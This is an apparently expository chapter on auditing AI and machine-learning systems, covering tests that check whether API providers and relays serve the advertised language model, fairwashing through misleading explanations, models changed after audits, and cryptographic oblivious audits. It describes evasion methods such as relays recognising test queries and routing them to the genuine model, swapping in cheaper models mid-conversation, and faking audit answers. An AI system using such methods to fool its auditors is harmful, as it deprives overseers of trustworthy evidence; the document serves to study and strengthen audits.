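The theorems assume that the platform falsifies only the API's answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this assumption essential, because a regulator who sees only false data cannot audit the platform reliably. A platform that recognises scraping bots could show them special pages, so the bots have to imitate human behaviour and keep their query rates low. Even a public source may be unreliable, as the reported deletions from Meta's Ad Library suggest.

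The rule must also be correct. If the video platform paid new creators a bonus, an accurate API would report more than their videos seem to have earned, and the regulator would suspect fraud. Real audits often have to use rougher rules. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a study of how YouTube stops paying for some videos. The study used topics that Reddit had banned or restricted to estimate what YouTube would consider controversial. A mismatch between Reddit and YouTube is weak evidence that either company has lied.

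Replacing the API completely can take many queries. To reconstruct the earnings of 93 creators, the regulator would have to look up about 7,300 videos. If the regulator can make enough public queries to audit the platform without the API, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend estimating the property from the public data and using the API only for comparison. They also warn that scraped data may not count as legal evidence. In that case, an inconsistency might justify a closer investigation but couldn't prove a violation in court.

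### A developer interface and the product people use

Channels can also give different answers when none of them is dishonest. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reported on how seven AI search and chat services answered common questions from US voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of a sample of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. For Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, the figure was one in three.

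The next month, the US broadcaster NPR covered the study in a report by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of the report, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson said that the testers had done part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

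The usual worry, shared by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, is that the API will look better than the product, but Anthropic suggested that its API may have looked worse. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Companies add their own instructions to the chatbots on their websites, and Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's instructions on Claude.ai to improve its answers to requests for voting advice. Such a change can affect the website without changing the API.

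The testers' comparison is the right kind of evidence, but a finding of "comparable" needs a sample size and a margin of error. If one in three answers is wrong, estimating the difference between the two channels' error rates to within ten percentage points takes about 170 answers from each channel, and estimating it to within five points takes about 680. Asking both channels the same questions would probably reduce these numbers, since some questions are harder than others in either channel.

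### Comparing an API with a reference copy

For an open-weight model, the auditor can run a reference copy as the second source. As the theorem on verifiable APIs would suggest, the auditor can use the copy alone to learn how the advertised model behaves, and needs the API only to check whether customers get that model.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can give different replies to the same prompt. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues allows for this. The auditor sends a prompt to the API once and generates 100 replies to it with the local copy. To score each reply, including the API's, the auditor uses the local copy to rank the possible next words by probability at each step, then averages the logarithms of the chosen words' ranks. The auditor then records where the API's score ranks among the 100 local scores.

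If the two models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to land at any rank. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should spread evenly, and a standard statistical test can check this. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and each goes to the API only once, so the audit would be hard for a provider to recognise.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced anywhere from none to all of a model's replies with those of another model, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had secretly added instructions that disable a model's safeguards, and between 0.39 and 0.64 when it had compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, which makes it cheaper to run. Compression to 8 bits mostly escaped detection, with an average of 0.05 for two of the three models, which is no more than the false-alarm rate.

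The test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials on one provider's live service and 99% on another's. When the researchers ran the advertised models themselves on a different graphics processor, the test flagged them in only 6% to 9% of trials. The results show that the two providers' replies differed from the reference copy's, but the test can't distinguish deliberate substitution from a different configuration.

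An audit can flag a model over a trivial difference in its output. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats API audits as a comparison between two samples of text, and Zhu and colleagues ran a version that compares the samples character by character. It flagged a Mistral model on one service in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers put the space back, the character-by-character test's rate fell to 21%.

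### Stored fingerprints of closed models

Nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model, but an auditor can record patterns in its output. When asked for a random number, a language model tends to give some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models.

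The test uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor sends each prompt to the official API 1,000 times and records how often the model makes each choice. These frequencies are the model's fingerprint. To audit a relay, the auditor sends it each prompt 50 times, 250 requests in all, and uses a chi-squared test to compare the relay's frequencies with the fingerprint.

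Suppose the official model answers 7 in 700 of 1,000 replies and the relay answers 7 in 20 of 50. The chi-squared statistic is about 20, and an honest relay would produce a difference that large less than once in 100,000 audits. Other prompts may show no difference, so the method combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005.

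Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from ten families, running 1,000 audits on each of the 240 ordered pairs of an advertised model and a substitute. For most pairs the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001, and even for the hardest pair it was about 0.005. When the relay served the advertised model, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, plus at most 96 cents to record the fingerprint.

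For those four models, the test made the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time. This figure is a poor measure of false alarms, because only one in 16 of the simulated relays was honest. A test that flagged every relay would have been right 94% of the time.

The stored fingerprints can also help the auditor identify the substitute and estimate what share of requests the relay sends to it. In simulations where half of the requests went to a substitute, the typical error in the estimated share was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000. The simulated relay mixed its models at random, but a real relay could send anything that looks like a test to the genuine model.

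### How closely the reference must match

Both methods assume that the reference and the audited service use the same settings. Miao and colleagues tested what happens when a relay serves the right model but changes the settings. They tried 26 changes on up to four models:

| Change by the relay | Share of audits that flagged the unchanged model |
|---|---|
| Minor: a neutral instruction, slightly different randomness, a shorter output limit | Claude Sonnet 5.5: up to 31%; the other three: often, under some changes |
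| Moderate: instructions to answer directly, in lowercase or in a data format | DeepSeek Flash: 99% to 100%; Claude and GLM-5.3: varied widely |
| Large: a persona, a long added text, a preference for one position on the list, very low randomness | GPT-6 Sol: 100%; GLM-5.3: 94% to 100% |

Some large changes never triggered an alarm for Claude or DeepSeek, so the apparent size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

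False alarms at these rates would make the test hard to use on its own. Suppose one relay in ten substitutes a cheaper model and the other nine add a harmless instruction. If the test catches every substitution but also flags 31% of the honest relays, it will flag 38 of every 100 relays, and 28 of those will be honest.

Earlier messages in a conversation can have the same effect as a changed setting. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) recorded models' habits in new conversations and tested the same models in the middle of long ones. Random-number questions led to a false alarm in 28% of long conversations with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and in all long conversations with the open model Gemma-3-27B. When asked for a random digit, Gemma picked 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. The two-sample test from *Model Equality Testing* did worse, rejecting each of nine honest models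 in at least 55% of trials.

Conversation history can also hide a real substitution. A relay can let the genuine model answer the first four messages and a cheaper one answer the rest. This saves 52% to 61% of the cost, because each request includes the whole conversation so far, which makes later requests longer. The cheaper model picks up the style of the earlier replies. A program trained to recognise models by their writing detected DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written all the replies, but only 72% after a switch from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

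Tian's solution is to give the official model the same conversation history as the relay. At each audited message, the auditor collects four replies from the official model and ranks the relay's reply among them by how typical it is of the advertised model. One message is weak evidence, since an honest reply has a one-in-five chance of ranking last. But an honest relay would rank last four times in a row only about once in 600 audits. With four audited messages per conversation, the test flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and 81% of those with a substituted model. The 16 official replies for each conversation cost about 45 US cents for Claude Sonnet.

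The auditor makes no special requests in this test. The usual tests use special questions, such as those about random numbers or the model's identity. A simple classifier recognised 98% of these questions and mistook only 1% of real users' requests for tests. A relay could use such a classifier to send test questions to the genuine model.

How closely the other settings must match depends on the score. Tian tried two kinds on open models. One comes from a classifier trained to tell models apart, and the other is the probability that the advertised model assigns to the reply. When an honest relay changed the randomness, added an instruction or compressed the model to 8 bits, the test with the classifier score flagged between 0% and 14% of conversations, compared with 5% to 7% by chance alone. The test with the probability score raised a false alarm every time the randomness changed. The classifier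 score therefore suits an auditor who wants to know which model a relay serves, and the probability score suits one whose contract also fixes the settings.

The remedy in *API-TAIL* is to set the alarm threshold high enough to cover many legitimate configurations. This requires the model's weights and makes it easier for a very similar substitute to pass.

The reference also has to be recent. In one of Tian's earlier runs, the official replies were two to four days newer than the relay's, and the test flagged three of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. Tian therefore recommends collecting both sets of replies within the same minute. The relay test of Miao and colleagues saves work by reusing a stored fingerprint, but an auditor would have to record a new one whenever the official model may have changed.

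## When the provider supplies the proxy or changes the target

A lender that wants to keep its model secret can offer the regulator a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to explain how it makes decisions. The regulator can then use the simpler model as a proxy, but the lender built it and has a reason to make it look fair.

### Explanations that look fairer than the system

A company is fairwashing when it makes a system look fair while the system's decisions stay unfair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that explanations make this possible. Their targets were two random forests, one predicting income from US census data and the other predicting reoffending in Florida. For each, they looked for the rule list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the target's parity gap.

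| Dataset and groups | Target's gap, in points | Explanation's gap, in points | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, by sex | 13 | 5.8 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism, by race | 17 | 8.0 | 74.8% |

The explanations also seemed to depend less on the protected attribute. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important input to the income model but the least important input to its explanation.

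The bound on the gap shows why this is possible. An explanation of the lender's model could approve 100 minority applicants whom the lender refuses and match every other decision. Its approval rate would then be 60% for both groups, so it would have 99% fidelity and still hide the whole ten-point gap.

Fidelity can also be high for trivial reasons. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult Income earn more than $50,000. A rule that predicted a low income for everyone would probably agree with the random forest about 80% of the time, and its parity gap would be zero.

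*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the experiment to four datasets, four kinds of target, three kinds of explanation and four measures of unfairness. Logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as their targets had a fidelity above 92% on the income data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. The credit card result matters little, because those targets had a parity gap of only two or three points, compared with 24 to 28 points on COMPAS.

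The 2019 study found that fidelity was slightly lower on people outside the group for which the explanation was made. In the sequel, this drop was usually too small for an auditor to expose a misleading explanation by testing it on new people. Updating the target did not reliably expose misleading explanations either. One explanation matched a neural network on 95% of the income data and three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

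Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the range of gaps among all simple models above a given fidelity. If every such model has a gap close to the target's, no explanation with that fidelity can make the target look much fairer than it is. The range was wider on the income data than on COMPAS, so a faithful explanation is weaker evidence of fairness on the income data.

### Comparing the explanation's errors across groups

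The explanation that hid the lender's gap made all its mistakes on minority applicants. It approved 20% of the minority applicants whom the lender had refused, and none of the refused majority applicants. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of difference into a test.

For each group, let T be the share of the lender's approvals that the explanation also approves, and F the share of the lender's refusals that it approves. If the lender approves a share p of a group, the explanation approves T·p + F·(1 − p) of it. When T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

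explanation's gap = (T − F) · target's gap.

With T at 95% and F at 5%, a ten-point gap appears as nine points. The explanation can hide more than that one point only if T or F differs between the groups.

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that every explanation of an unfair model understates the gap at least a little. This is true when the rates are equal across groups, but not in general. A proxy that wrongly refuses 5% of the lender's applicants in each group, and makes no other mistakes, shows the correct ten-point gap. Its T differs between the groups, at 90% for the minority and 91.7% for the majority.

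The test combines the differences in the rates into a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the rates match, and flags the explanation if the divergence exceeds a threshold. In one COMPAS experiment, where decision trees explained a random forest, halving the gap the trees showed quadrupled the divergence.

The test works only with a strict threshold. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, a provider who knew about the test could pass it at a threshold of 0.2 with an explanation that showed no gap. At 0.1, the fairest explanation that passed still showed a gap of 10.7 points, so the provider could hide only half of the model's gap.

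Honest providers may also fail a strict threshold. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that some divergence is inevitable whenever the explanation is imperfect. Balagopalan and colleagues found large differences in fidelity between groups even when nobody was trying to deceive.

The test needs the lender's real decisions about people from both groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues imagine people who suspect discrimination sending the auditor their data and the decisions they received. An auditor with a random sample of real decisions could compute the gap directly and ignore the explanation, so the test is more useful when the sample is skewed. If the lender refused most of the people who complain, their approval rates are a poor guide to the lender's overall rates. T and F can still be accurate, because the auditor computes them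 separately for approved and refused applicants.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) later objected that the provider knows everything the test uses, so it can look for an explanation that passes. They raise this as part of a broader case for keeping some of the auditor's knowledge secret.

Other explanations only list the inputs that mattered most, so the auditor has no predictions to compare. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes AXE, a quality score for these explanations. In the paper's replication of a known attack, the correct explanations always scored higher on AXE than the manipulated ones.

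A provider can also supply a doctored sample of its records instead of a model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines whether statistical tests can tell such samples from the original data. On one dataset, manipulation could escape detection when the sample was 10% of the data, but not when it was 20%.

### Changing the model after the audit

If the lender supplies no explanation, answers every query honestly, and then switches to a model that gives the same answers to those queries, Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof estimates would remain within tolerance. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if the lender's model class can fit any data, no method of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling.

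The argument has four steps:

1. The new model must repeat the old answers, so the queried applicants contribute the same amount to the gap whichever model the lender chooses.
2. The class contains a model for every combination of decisions about the other applicants. The answers so far rule out none of these combinations.
3. The gap is at one extreme if the new model approves all the remaining minority applicants and refuses all the remaining majority applicants. It is at the other extreme if the model does the reverse.
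4. The distance between the extremes is therefore the unqueried share of the minority plus the unqueried share of the majority.

This distance depends on how many applicants the auditor has queried from each group, but not on which ones or what the lender answered. A random sample therefore does as well as a carefully chosen one with the same number from each group.

The random sample that gave the lender's gap to within two points covered the whole minority but only 20% of the majority. The lender could afterwards change its decisions for the other 80% of the majority, so the possible gaps would span 80 points. An auditor who doesn't know the model class is in the same position, because any combination of decisions is then possible.

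Few real models can fit every possible set of decisions about a whole population. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any sample up to a certain size and still predict well outside it. Their bound is weak because it is zero or negative whenever the auditor queries the same share of each group. The evidence for realistic models comes mainly from their experiments.

They tried linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, with 500 combinations of settings, on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people. They measured each model class's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for a perfect fit. They then queried a random tenth of each dataset and estimated the range of gaps among the models that fit the answers.

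The range grew with capacity. On the income data and a small dataset of school students, the classes with the highest capacity had ranges close to the theoretical maximum. On COMPAS, no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the ranges were smaller. Linear models were easy to audit on the two larger datasets but harder on the student data, where even a simple model can fit much of the data.

The classes that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, so auditing is likely to be easy if the company chooses its model for accuracy alone. But the company declares the class itself, and in most cases it could choose the class in its family that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were trees and linear models on the student data.

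### When knowing the model class helps

Knowing the hypothesis class helps an auditor only if the class excludes many possible behaviours. Suppose a lending programme can approve any of its 10,000 applicants, but no more than 50 in total. The gap is at most 5 points in the minority's favour, if all 50 belong to the minority, and at most 0.6 points in the majority's favour, if all 50 belong to the majority. The auditor therefore knows, before sending any queries, that the gap lies within a range 5.6 points wide. Knowing that a lender uses a large neural network rules out almost nothing.

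Without a restrictive class, even a nearly perfect proxy describes the target only as it was during the audit. The proxy can still help to reveal a later change, but only if the auditor sends new queries that the lender doesn't recognise. Repeating the old queries would be useless, because the lender would return the same answers. Suppose the proxy disagrees with the original model on 1% of the 1,000 minority applicants, and the lender then starts refusing another 100 of them. Among 100 new minority applicants, the auditor would expect about one mismatch if nothing had changed and about 11 after the change.

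Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators should have more than black-box access. Two papers from November 2026 support this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers to recognise when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. Access to the classifier's internal values mattered more for this task than the number of queries or the size of the detector, but less than either for estimating the parity gap. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot tell from queries alone whether a company edited or selected a model to change particular decisions, but can detect the edits from training data and code, and the selection as well from a model search plan registered in advance.

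### Checking answers against the auditor's own labels

A provider may also leave its model unchanged but falsify its answers during the audit. To catch this, the auditor needs an independent estimate of the honest answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) uses scraped public data for this purpose. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use examples that the auditor has labelled privately, such as past borrowers known to have repaid or defaulted. A competent lender's model should usually agree with these labels, so they serve as a rough proxy for it.

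The auditor defines a set of plausible models:

plausible models = all h whose error on the labelled examples is below τ.

The lender passes if its answers show a small enough gap and fit some plausible model. If the answers differ from the labels too often, the auditor concludes that the lender has falsified some answers.

The labels must stay private, because a lender that knew the plausible set could pick answers from it that were also fair. Such answers exist whenever an audit is needed, since if every plausible model were unfair, the auditor could conclude that the lender's model was unfair without an audit.

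The size of the set determines how much the lender can hide. Suppose an honest model gets 15% of the labelled examples wrong and the auditor sets τ at 20%. Among 1,000 examples, split evenly between the two groups, the lender can add 50 wrong answers without exceeding τ. Each can shift the gap by 0.2 percentage points, so the lender can hide ten points of it. If an honest model were wrong only 2% of the time and τ were 3%, the lender could hide only two points.

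Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also derive the chance of detecting a lender that makes the smallest change needed to look fair. They treat each list of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space, and the plausible set as a ball around the auditor's labels. The chance of detection depends on n and on r, the distance from the labels to the nearest fair answers divided by the ball's radius. The auditor never detects the change if r is 0, which happens when the labels are perfectly fair, and always detects it if r is 1.

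For values in between, the published formula has a sign error, and with two answers and r = 0.5 it gives a "probability" of 1.16. Working through the geometry gives

P(detection) = 1 − (1/W) · [∫ sinⁿθ dθ + r·(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2)],

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos r, and W is the same integral from 0 to π/2. With 100 answers, the chance is about 20% for r = 0.1, 75% for r = 0.2 and over 97% for r = 0.3.

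These figures are probably too optimistic. The theorem assumes that the lender's true answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so this implies that the honest model is already nearly as inaccurate as the auditor will tolerate, and a small change easily pushes it out of the ball. If the honest model were more accurate, the lender could hide larger changes.

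The experiments are less encouraging than the theorem. The models predicted employment from Minnesota census data and features such as smiling from photographs of celebrities. Providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, often the entire original gap. Honest models contradicted the labels on roughly 10% to 20% of examples, so providers could give many false answers without being detected.

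The researchers then set τ to the error rate of the most accurate model they could train and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. For smiling, which is easy to predict, the amount a provider could hide fell towards zero. In the other three cases, the provider could still hide some, however many queries the auditor sent. A threshold this strict could also flag an honest provider whose model is slightly less accurate than the best one.

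### Hiding the queries from the provider

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 instead keeps the auditor's choice of queries secret. The auditor and the lender first agree on a large set of candidate applicants. The lender records its decision on each candidate in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, so the lender can't change it unnoticed. The auditor then reads the decisions for a random sample of candidates, without the lender learning which ones.

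This last step uses private information retrieval. To read one entry, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at that entry's position and zeros elsewhere. The lender cannot read the list, but it can multiply its table by the list and return a result that only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor learns no answers outside its sample, so the lender reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit.

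In an ordinary audit, the lender can falsify just enough answers in the sample to pass. Here it has to falsify answers throughout the candidate set and hope that the sample contains enough of them. Let g be the amount by which the true gap exceeds the limit, n_min the size of the smaller group in the sample, and N_min its size in the candidate set. To pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough for the lender to falsify

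(g + √(2·ln(4/δ)/n_min)) · N_min

answers. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. For the formula to apply, the legal limit must be at least as large as this margin.

Suppose there are 2,000 candidates and the auditor reads 400 answers, with both groups equally represented. To hide one percentage point, the lender needs only two false answers in an ordinary audit, but the formula gives 219 for a 95% chance of passing an oblivious audit. The proof by Godinot and colleagues shows only that 219 is enough, although they present it as the number the lender must falsify. If approval rates are near 50%, a normal approximation gives about 84 for the same 95% chance, and ten false answers give the lender a roughly even chance of passing.

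The auditor again relies on check queries, whose answers it already knows, so its chance of catching the lender depends on the share of answers the lender falsifies. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so a larger candidate set alone does not make cheating easier to detect. The safety margin improves detection by raising the share of false answers. With five check queries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the auditor detects cheating about 2% of the time when two answers in 400 are false, 16% when 84 in 2,000 are false, and 37% when 219 in 2,000 are false.

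In calculations for seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection. With 50 check queries, the chance rose from 68% to 90% for race on COMPAS. On a dataset of hateful social media posts, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the smaller group made up 8% of the data and the gap was under one percentage point. The doubling is largely due to the set-up, in which the simulated provider hid half of its gap in the ordinary audit. In the oblivious audit, it removed the whole gap because the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap in all seven cases.

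Secret queries could also limit what the lender can change after the audit. The argument about models that fit any data depends on the lender knowing which answers it must keep. Suppose it doesn't, and it later refuses another 100 of the 1,000 minority applicants. If the auditor resubmits 100 of its secret minority queries through the public website, the chance that none of the answers has changed is below one in 10,000.

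The cryptography takes little time or bandwidth. Once the table is set up, reading one entry from a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes/no answers, takes about a millisecond and eight kibibytes of traffic. For a table of eight gibibytes, it takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. Running the model on every candidate is likely to take more computation, especially if the model is a large language model.

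The protocol depends on the lender's cooperation and on a candidate set that represents its real applicants. It also needs check queries that the lender cannot recognise, with reliable answers from paid labellers or from the public service. The lender knows the candidate set, so it can still falsify its answers across the whole set. Running the model on encrypted inputs would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive for most audits today.
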